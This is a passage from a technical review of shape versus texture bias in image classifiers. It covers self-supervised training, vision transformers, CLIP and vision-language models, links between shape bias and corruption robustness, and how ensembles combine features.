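ImageNet's labels may encourage networks to use texture. Many of the classes are dog breeds with similar outlines, so a network needs the texture of the coat to tell them apart. If this were the main cause, networks trained without labels should depend less on texture. Hermann and colleagues tested this with four training tasks that need no labels.

In the rotation task, the network determines whether a photograph is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the exemplar task, it learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR does the same with stronger alterations, including colour distortion and blur. BigBiGAN trains one network to generate images from lists of numbers and another to convert images into such lists. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels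 and ran the cue-conflict test.

| Training task | AlexNet, shape bias (%) | ResNet-50, shape bias (%) | ResNet-50, shape answers (%) | ResNet-50, texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 29.8 | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| Exemplar | 29.9 | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Class labels, SimCLR's alterations | – | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |

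SimCLR seems to reduce the texture preference considerably, but a network trained with labels on images altered in the same way had an even higher shape bias. The alterations therefore explain the improvement better than the absence of labels does. Learning to detect rotation raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 10 points but hardly changed its share of shape answers, so the network mostly became worse at naming textures. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle does not help a network detect rotation. Every network in the table still favoured texture, although the final layers were trained with labels, which could have restored some of the preference.

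DINOv2, a more recent method, also trains a network without labels. The network learns to give matching outputs for different crops of a photograph and to predict the features of hidden patches. Predicting hidden patches should encourage it to learn how parts fit together. Matching crops could encourage it to learn either shape or texture, because it can match a cat's head to the whole cat by learning how cats are built or by detecting the same fur in both crops. The exemplar task also matches crops, and its low score is consistent with matching by texture.

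The evidence on DINOv2 is mixed too. It did much better than a label-trained transformer on the visual anagrams, where the same pieces form two animals. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* also tests whether a model can find which of three pictures contains the same shape as a fourth, though the shape may be rotated. When the shapes and backgrounds had plain colours, comparing DINOv2's outputs directly gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time. With a new texture on every shape and background, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing would give. CLIP's accuracy fell from 76 to 40 per cent. So a network can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts while its overall output depends heavily on surface appearance.

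### Attention in place of convolution

In a vision transformer, distant patches can exchange information from the first layer, which might make it easier to use an object's overall form. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about the same number of weights, and found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S. Training on stylised images raised DeiT-S's shape bias to 93 per cent, but the model then classified only 52.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The 93 per cent is close to the human score and above the 81 per cent that Geirhos and colleagues reported for ResNet-50.

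They also blacked out half of each photograph in squares of 16 × 16 pixels. DeiT-S still classified 70 per cent of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 dropped to 0.1 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This difference probably overstates the transformer's advantage in using scattered parts of an object, because the black squares coincided with the patches into which DeiT-S divides an image and left its other patches intact. ResNet-50's sliding windows crossed the edges of the squares and picked up false contours throughout the image.

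The training recipes also differ. Naseer and colleagues note that vision transformers typically train on heavily altered images, and such alterations can raise a convolutional network's shape bias too. Their comparison matches the two networks in size but not in training.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) removes one of these differences by comparing four vision transformers with a ResNet-50 trained on the same two image collections, the usual ImageNet and a larger version of it. The transformers again had a higher shape bias. But even the smaller transformers have more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the comparison does not control for size. Further training on altered images raised the shape bias of both kinds of network.

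The transformers had a higher shape bias but were not more human-like in every respect. They made mistakes on the same images as people more often than ResNet-50 did. But when Tuli and colleagues compared which wrong categories the models and people chose, ResNet-50 was closer to people. Shape bias cannot measure this difference because it leaves out every answer that matches neither the image's shape nor its texture.

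Hermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether convolution itself causes the texture preference. They replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention and kept the training settings the same. Shape bias was 20.2 per cent with attention and 23.2 per cent with convolution, so convolution does not seem to be the cause. However, each position could attend only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so the experiment did not test the long-range exchange of information that is supposed to give transformers their advantage.

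They also tested three convolutional networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, which scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent. The network that best matched measurements from brains and behaviour had the middle score, no better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Transformers have less of an advantage in tests that remove cues one at a time. Burgert and colleagues found that a vision transformer performed about as well on shuffled tiles as a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. After the fine shuffle, ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the transformer DeiT and 71 per cent for Swin, also a transformer.

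Architecture may still matter, because two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept only 24 and 22 per cent. MobileNetV3 is small, but EfficientNet has more weights than ResNet-50, so a lack of capacity cannot explain both results. Burgert and colleagues used models that had already been trained in different ways, and they say the effects of architecture and training still need to be separated.

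### More images and more weights

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* and found that very large training sets had the biggest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million images handled out-of-distribution images better than a vision transformer trained on about one million. Several models had a stronger shape bias than ordinary convolutional networks, but none matched people.

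The networks trained on more data also had different kinds of labels. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images, learned from labels that another network had generated. In a statistical analysis, the benefit of more data depended on the training objective, and transformers had a separate advantage. The comparison supports using more data, but it gives no single figure for how much data alone contribute to shape bias.

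Dehghani and colleagues scaled a vision transformer up to 22 billion weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, describe its shape bias as near human. They point out that such models need huge amounts of data, so the result cannot be credited to the number of weights alone.

In a more controlled comparison at a smaller scale, Hermann and colleagues trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings. The more accurate networks had a higher shape bias and gave more shape answers, but the share of texture answers showed no significant trend with accuracy. Better architectures apparently extract more shape information from the same photographs, though these networks differ in design as well as size.

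### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$. During training it receives images with their captions and learns to give each image and its own caption similar outputs, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. To classify an image $x$, it compares the image with a short text $t_c$ for each class and chooses the closest:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \cos\big(f(x), g(t_c)\big)$$

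A network trained on captions such as "a cat asleep on a piano" benefits from recognising several objects and how they relate, while one trained on breed labels benefits from telling similar coats apart. Training on captions could therefore make texture less useful, but captions also mention materials and patterns, so the effect is not certain in advance.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60 per cent for CLIP with a large vision transformer. The evidence conflicts on whether captions have the same effect on convolutional networks. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports a strong shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional image networks. But Gavrikov and colleagues list a score of only about 21 per cent for CLIP with a ResNet-50, almost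 the same as for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. If this figure is representative, CLIP's high scores depend on combining captions with a transformer.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, provides better evidence about the objective. The shape bias of one version of CLIP fell from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Either ImageNet's photographs or training on its class labels could have caused the drop. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP keeps its shape bias if it is fine-tuned on the same photographs but still trained to match images with text. The change of objective therefore seems to reduce shape bias more than the photographs do. However, matching images with text may simply change CLIP less, because the model already does it.

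Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added language to ordinary training without using captioned images. In one method, a frozen language model turns a description of every class into a list of numbers. The image network learns the labels as usual, with an extra penalty if the similarities between its activations differ from the similarities between the descriptions:

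$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_{\text{image}} - S_{\text{text}}\rVert^2$$

Here $S_{\text{image}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are tables of the similarity between each pair of the $N$ examples in a batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the descriptions of "cat" and "lion" are alike, the network learns to give cats and lions similar activations. The other method passes the image features through a frozen block of the language model before classification.

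Both methods shifted small networks towards shape on conflict images, and the first raised accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet from 58.7 to 65.6 per cent. The meaning of the descriptions may explain only part of such gains. On a face dataset with misleading hair colour, the first method raised accuracy from 61.3 to 72.1 per cent, but descriptions assigned to the wrong classes still raised it to 68.9. Gowda and colleagues did not report this control for the shape test, so much of the shift towards shape may come from the extra constraint rather than from language.

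### Classifiers built from image generators

An image generator can also work as a classifier. In the version based on diffusion, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to an image, and the model predicts that noise with the help of a description of each class in turn. The class that gives the smallest average error is the answer:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb E\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{noisy}}, c)\rVert^2$$

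where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. For a cat with elephant skin, the program compares how well "cat" and "elephant" help the model to separate the picture from the noise. Jaini and colleagues tested classifiers built from generators, which Gavrikov and colleagues described in 2024 as the only known models with a human level of shape bias.

Generators' shape bias may come from having to account for a whole image, not just a few telling patches. It may also come from the noise used in training, which hides fine surface patterns before it hides large forms. Noisy training images also raise ResNet-50's shape bias. Generators also learn from captions and very large datasets. Their scores show that models can match people on this test, but not which of these differences is responsible.

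### Can a prompt change the cue?

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network, often CLIP's, to a large language model. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models which of 16 categories best described each cue-conflict image. Their shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 per cent, and most models were above CLIP's 60 per cent. The researchers concluded that adding language changes how models use visual cues.

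They also compared each of 11 models with its own image network. The difference in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost exactly zero. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. A language model can change the shape bias, but these results do not show that it generally increases it. Most of the models' advantage in shape bias over an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was already present in their image networks.

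Changing the prompt also moved the shape bias, to between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. The prompts either asked for the shape or the texture, or used wording found by an automated search. Models were easier to move towards texture than further towards shape. The search used the test images, so the prompts it found may work less well on other images. Instructions only partly steer people too. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

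*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, on seven other conflicts. One combines the coarse forms of one photograph with the fine detail of another, a conflict related to, but not the same as, the one between shape and texture. People chose the photograph that supplied the coarse forms 79.5 per cent of the time, and no model did so more than 61 per cent.

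| Qwen3.5-9B, answers that match the requested cue (%) | Neutral prompt | Targeted prompt | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written word over the object | 12.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Object in the background | 47.1 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Coarse forms | 55.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| Fine detail | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |

A prompt can make this model read the word printed across a picture almost every time, but it has much less control over coarse and fine detail. Decoding experiments suggest that this is because a prompt can only select information that reaches the language model in a usable form. A linear decoder could recover the written word and the object with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, but the coarse and fine images with at most 72 per cent, at any layer of any model.

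The last column shows the results after the researchers inserted 32 learned tokens, or lists of numbers, into the image network without changing its weights. The frozen network could evidently make the coarse and fine images available, but not in response to ordinary prompts.

In these experiments, Qwen3.5 chose the object over the written word 29 per cent of the time with 0.8 billion weights and 97 per cent of the time with 27 billion. Most other preferences, including the one between coarse and fine detail, stayed fairly stable across sizes. Larger models followed targeted prompts better on average.

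Texture can interfere even when the prompt asks only for shape. In the shape-matching test described above, people made almost no mistakes, while the best vision-language model of those tested in 2025 was right 79 per cent of the time when both texture and orientation varied. With the outlines of familiar objects, such as cars and chairs, the best score was 91 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 58 per cent of the unfamiliar shapes correctly when it did so directly. When it first described each shape in words and a second model chose from the descriptions alone, the score was 68 per cent. The paper suggests that these models match shapes largely by verbal features such as "ragged" or "bulky", which they often assign differently when the texture changes.

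### Keeping only the strongest activations

Most of these changes require a new model or new training. Li and colleagues instead altered how existing convolutional networks use their activations. If $F_i(p)$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $p$, their method computes

$$F'_i(p) = \begin{cases} F_i(p) & \text{if } |F_i(p)| \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest in map } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

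When $K$ was 10 or 20 per cent of the positions, AlexNet and VGG-16 reached a shape bias as high as that of the leading vision transformers in the comparison, without retraining. Images synthesised from only the weaker activations contained mainly texture and colour, while those synthesised from the strongest activations preserved parts of objects. This is likely because a texture produces moderate responses that add up over a large area, whereas a distinctive contour produces a strong response in a few places.

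The increase in shape bias may reflect only the loss of texture information. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with the sparse step built in, then tested it on stylised photographs. Accuracy rose from 49.3 to 55.4 per cent, and from 52.4 to 59.7 per cent on a second set of ten classes. It also rose slightly on ordinary photographs. But Doshi and colleagues found little or no gain from sparse activation on visual anagrams, so it probably strengthens the use of local shape more than the use of a whole object's arrangement.

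### Which comparisons isolate one factor

Hermann and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of architecture when they replaced convolution with local attention, and to one of training objective when they compared SimCLR with training on labels, using images altered in the same way. Each change shifted shape bias by only about 3 points, which could be chance, given how much copies of the same network differed in Ritter and colleagues' test. Comparing the two ways of fine-tuning CLIP also keeps the photographs constant, and comparing a vision-language model with its own image network isolates the effect of the language stage, including its training.

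The larger differences come from less controlled comparisons. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 match in size but were trained with different recipes. Tuli and colleagues compared networks that were trained on the same photographs but differed in size. CLIP, DINOv2, the 22-billion-weight transformer and the image generators each differ from a standard ResNet-50 in architecture, objective and data. To separate these factors, researchers would have to train convolutional networks and transformers of equal size on the same images, with the same alterations, once with labels and once with captions.

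## Does relying more on shape make a network more accurate or robust?

Many researchers have tried to raise shape bias because the title of a 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". A robust network stays accurate when images change, for example through noise, blur or fog. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that rain, snow and camera noise easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

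### What stylised training achieved

They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three that had also been trained on stylised images. They also used each network as the core of an object detector, which has to draw a box around every object and name it.

To measure robustness they used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage, or corruptions, to photographs at five strengths. If $E_{c,s}$ is a network's error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

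$$\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

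The network trained on both kinds of image and then on photographs alone beat the ordinary one on all three measures. Training on both without the photograph-only stage gave the best robustness, with lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

In separate distortion tests, the network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion, including noise and low contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the network came to rely on the many sharp edges in paintings. On ImageNet-C, its error for one type of noise was 71.2, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary network, but its error for out-of-focus images was 88.8, compared with 74.7, and its average was no better. It also misclassifies 40 per cent of undamaged photographs, which raises its error on every corruption.

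Networks with a stronger shape bias did not consistently do better in these results. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured the shape bias of the same four networks. It was about 21 per cent for the ordinary network, 81 for the one trained only on stylised images, 33 for the one trained on both kinds of image, and 20 for the one with a final stage of training on photographs. The network with the strongest shape bias gained nothing in detection or average corruption error. The one with the best accuracy and detection score had about the same texture bias as the ordinary network. Its gains therefore cannot be credited to shape bias, though training on stylised images may have given it useful shape features that the conflict test misses.

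### Separating stylisation from shape

Repainting photographs makes their texture useless as a cue and also gives the network much more varied training images. Either change could improve robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using small ResNet-18 networks and 20 ImageNet classes.

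To encourage the use of shape without varied styles, they trained a network on edge maps, which show only the contours that an edge detector finds in a photograph. To add varied styles while leaving texture useful, they repainted the edge maps and blended each one equally with its original photograph:

$$I_{\text{blend}} = 0.5\,I_{\text{stylised edges}} + 0.5\,I_{\text{photograph}}$$

The photograph's own texture stays visible in the blend, so a network can still learn from that texture. All networks except the ordinary one then trained further on a mixture that included unaltered photographs. Every network ended with about 87 per cent accuracy on undamaged images, which avoids the low starting accuracy that complicates the results of training on stylised images alone.

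| Training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blend produced half as many shape answers as edge maps but gave the highest accuracy. Repainting the edge maps added almost 10 points. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation improves robustness because it varies the appearance of images while keeping them close to real photographs, and that shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the collection worked nearly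 as well as styles from paintings.

Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, but the usual ratio would rank the networks differently. The network trained on stylised photographs would have the highest shape bias, at 94 per cent (34/36), while the one trained on edge maps would score 75 per cent because it still classifies many images by texture. The ratio does not support the original claim either, because the edge-map network is less robust than the ordinary network, which scores only 22 per cent.

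The researchers repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Edge maps again lowered accuracy on corrupted images in all three. The blend did about as well as stylised photographs in ResNet-50 and slightly worse in the other two.

However, edge maps are a narrow way to teach shape. A network trained on thin, clean contours may fail when noise adds false edges or blur removes real ones. The experiment shows that a network can rely more on shape without becoming more robust, but other shape features might still help.

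The researchers also kept an ordinary network's convolutional weights fixed and retrained only its normalisation layers, which multiply each feature map by one learned number and add another. Retraining these layers on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43 to 77 per cent, and retraining them on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. This suggests that ordinary training already produces features that can withstand blur, and others that respond to shape, but gives both too little weight. The method is not a practical defence, because the network has to train on the damage it will face.

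### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the claim more broadly by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Shape bias and robustness were only loosely connected, as the networks below show.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
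| Newer recipe (torchvision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 |
| Heavy random distortion (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |

The newer recipe improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted images and sketches while slightly lowering shape bias. Heavy random distortion raised shape bias and gave the best results on corrupted images and sketches. Among all 48 networks, those with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

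In the fifteen networks with adversarial training, stronger changes to the training images steadily raised shape bias. But these networks' accuracy on sketches and other artistic versions, and under attack, was highest when shape bias was around 50 per cent and then fell. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on sketches and similar images, which lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias they measured, including shape bias, can explain how well a network performs under new conditions.

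*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training gives networks smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. These filters would also weaken fine texture, so they could make a network both more resistant to attack and more likely to follow shape, without either change causing the other. The same paper found that individual units in these networks were not strongly specialised for shape or texture.

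Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their adversarially trained networks are very similar because they share almost all their training settings. The correlations across the whole collection therefore depend partly on how many of these networks it includes.

### Corruptions that damage shape more than texture

If relying on shape helps because shape survives damage to an image, it should help less when the damage affects contours. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects. They replaced about half of one network's training images with versions that emphasise contours, and about half of the other's with versions whose patches were shuffled.

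| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Shape-trained | Texture-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 45.6 | 41.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 |

The shape-trained network was better on average, but it was worse on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image in waves. Qiu and colleagues explain that these corruptions change contours more than texture. The stylised network's trouble with blur fits this explanation. But the researchers also note that these corrupted images may be more like the texture-trained network's training data. Shuffled patches preserve small contours and parts, so that network may have learned local shape as well as texture.

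The better cue also depended on the type of object. Qiu and colleagues trained further networks on either shape images alone or shuffled patches alone, which tested texture. On uncorrupted images of animals, the shape networks were 69 per cent accurate and the texture networks 74 per cent, while on man-made objects the shape networks scored 71 per cent and the texture networks 62. On corrupted images, texture was still slightly better for animals (28 per cent against 25), but shape was much better for man-made objects (34 against 19). An average over many classes can therefore favour shape or texture depending on which objects the test contains.

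Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 on 100 classes with each of 39 image alterations. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on tests with changed styles, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on tests with noise, blur and similar damage. The first trend is partly built in, because one of the five style tests is the same set of conflict images they used to measure shape bias. The second trend combines noise with blur, which had opposite effects in the main comparison by Qiu and colleagues.

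Some alterations improved both accuracy and robustness. Bending the images along a grid raised accuracy from 89.1 to 94.9 per cent on ordinary photographs and from 43.0 to 48.7 per cent on the noise group. However, each altered training set was twice as large as the original, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. Elastic distortion lowered average robustness by 3.5 points even with the extra training.

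### Why the correlations disagree

Studies using the conflict test disagree about whether networks with more shape bias are more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. The more accurate networks had a stronger preference for texture among 32 ResNet-50 networks with different training, but a stronger preference for shape among networks with different architectures and the same kind of training.

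Both correlations can be correct because the two sets of networks varied in different ways. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50 networks had adversarial training, which tends to raise shape bias and lower accuracy. That alone could make texture bias correlate with higher accuracy. When architecture varies instead, more accurate networks may extract more shape information from the same photographs, as Hermann and colleagues' comparison of 16 convolutional networks suggested.

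Kim and colleagues blame the conflict test itself. Their REFINED-BIAS collection, which scores the recognition of outlines and textures separately, gave a more consistent result. Accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture, whether training or architecture varied. The same was true of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large models. On the study's preference score, the more accurate networks also leaned more towards shape, both when training varied and when architecture did.

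They also showed that a ratio can mislead. They stored the weights of trained networks at lower and lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy fell, as expected, but shape bias on the conflict images rose, even though the separate scores showed that the networks had become worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

These correlations are with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they do not measure robustness. They are partly to be expected, because a generally better classifier should recognise more of both the outlines and the textures. They also do not show that training a network to be more sensitive to either cue would make it more accurate.

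### Cause or by-product?

The best evidence that relying on shape makes a network more robust comes from three networks that Li and colleagues trained on similar mixed images, using shape labels, texture labels or both. In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, which includes all three, the network trained on shape labels classified 47.6 per cent of corrupted images correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for the one trained on texture labels and 41.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

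Training on stylised pictures is therefore not enough. The labels must also train the network to recognise an object as the same when its surface changes. This qualifies the explanation by Mummadi and colleagues, whose stylised images always kept the label of the original object. But the network trained on both labels did at least as well, with 48.3 per cent, so it became more robust without giving up texture. Its shape bias was 26 per cent, only 5 points above the ordinary network's. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the difference between 47.6 and 48.3 may be due to chance.

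A high shape bias score is thus mostly a by-product of training that also improves robustness. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, since the newer ResNet-50 recipe improved robustness without a high score, and edge maps raised the score but didn't make networks more robust. Learning to use shape probably helps when surfaces change and contours survive, as in sketches, but it can hurt when the contours are damaged. No experiment described here changed only a trained network's use of shape and then measured its robustness, so the size of any direct effect is unknown. Shape bias also predicts accuracy on noisy images less well than scores on the visual anagrams do.

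## Do ensembles use harder features than single networks?

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, each trained in the ordinary way from different random starting weights. This usually raises accuracy. The gain could come from some networks using fur and others using outlines, in which case an ensemble would be an easy way to bring harder features into the decision. It could also come from networks that all rely on the same cue but make different mistakes.

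### Why averaging helps

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten copies of ResNet-34, differing only in their random seeds, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean accuracy of the individual networks was 71.7 per cent, but averaging their outputs gave 76.9 per cent. Training ten such networks jointly as one large network gave 68.9 per cent, so the ensemble's greater size does not explain the gain.

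If network $i$ gives class $c$ the score $f_{i,c}(x)$ for image $x$, an ensemble of $L$ networks gives it

$$\bar f_c(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{i,c}(x)$$

If three networks give a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 for "cat" rather than "dog", the average is 0.6, so the two correct networks outweigh the wrong one. When each network errs on 30 per cent of images, a majority vote errs on 21.6 per cent if their errors are independent, but still on 30 per cent if they all err on the same images.

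If averaging the networks' predictions improves accuracy, the networks must make different mistakes, but they may still use the same cues. For example, three networks could all recognise cats by their fur, while each also fits different accidental details of the training photographs. Averaging would cancel some of the errors caused by those details and raise accuracy, but the ensemble would still ignore the cat's outline.

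Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that ensembles do better on photographs by averaging out random differences between networks, partly because the accuracies of the ten networks differ by only a few tenths of a point. This is weak evidence, since two networks can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. They also tested artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, where the accuracies of single networks varied more, yet ensembles brought little or no gain. Different random starts are therefore not enough to make an ensemble better than a single network, and the benefit depends on what the data contain.

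### One easy feature among harder ones

With artificial data, researchers can check which features each member of an ensemble uses. Shah and colleagues compared two datasets made of the slab features they had used to study simplicity bias. In one, every feature has five slabs, so all are equally complex. Single networks overfitted the deliberately small training set and reached about 75 per cent accuracy. Networks with different random starts relied on different features. Ensembles of five improved accuracy by about 15 per cent, and ensembles of ten by about 20 per cent.

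The other dataset has one simple but noisy feature and many seven-slab features that predict the label perfectly. The simple feature gives no information for half the examples, so a network that uses only this feature can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. Single networks reached that accuracy, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks did no better. Every network had learned nearly the same boundary on the simple feature, so they all misclassified the same examples.

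Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles in practice improve accuracy by combining simple, noisy features such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. They based this conjecture about photographs on results from lists of numbers, but a second group found the same behaviour in images.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, built collages from a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a photograph (CIFAR-10). Each of these four blocks shows one of two preselected classes, and in the training images all four match the label. Each of the four test sets has one block that matches the label and three that vary at random. A network that relies only on the digit is therefore accurate on one test set and at chance, 50 per cent, on the other three.

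| Accuracy on the test set where only this block is informative (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only this block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary training, best of 32 networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| With dropout, best of 32 | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| With output penalty, best of 32 | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |

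Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks for each method and repeated this five times. With ordinary training, even the best of the 32 used only the digit. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs, made no difference, and neither did two penalties that limit how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They say that no network rose above chance on the other blocks, although dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave slightly higher figures.

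These were small fully connected networks, which classify photographs poorly. For them the digit is both the easiest cue and the one that works best on new images. They could reach almost 90 per cent accuracy with the house number alone, but none of the 32 learned to use it when the digit was available, so an average of their outputs would not have used it either.

### Several features of the same class

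Allen-Zhu and Li propose a theory in which the members of an ensemble learn different features. For example, a car can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows, and they call each of these features a "view". Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

The simplest version has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class are visible in 80 per cent of images, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the other 10 per cent. Every image also contains a weak trace of the wrong class, much as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Suppose a car's two features are wheels and headlights, and a network's random start leads it to learn wheels. It then correctly classifies the 90 per cent of cars whose wheels are visible. Those images soon have almost no influence on training, as in gradient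 starvation. The remaining 10 per cent are too few for the network to learn headlights, so it memorises those images by their accidental details. It reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but 90 per cent on new ones.

Another network may learn headlights. If each feature is equally likely to be learned, the probability that $L$ networks between them cover both features of a class is

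$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L}$$

which is 75 per cent for three networks and 99.8 per cent for ten. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for two-layer convolutional networks on data with this structure. With high probability, a single network's error is at least 49 times that of the ensemble.

A single network has the capacity to learn both features, but training it on labels does not push it to learn the second. Training it to match the ensemble's output does, because that output is higher when both features are present. On CIFAR-100, networks trained this way averaged 73.6 per cent accuracy, about 2 points more than ordinary ones. An ensemble of ten of them reached 75.6 per cent, less than the original ensemble's 76.9 per cent. The theory predicts this, because combining networks adds less when each has already learned most of the features.

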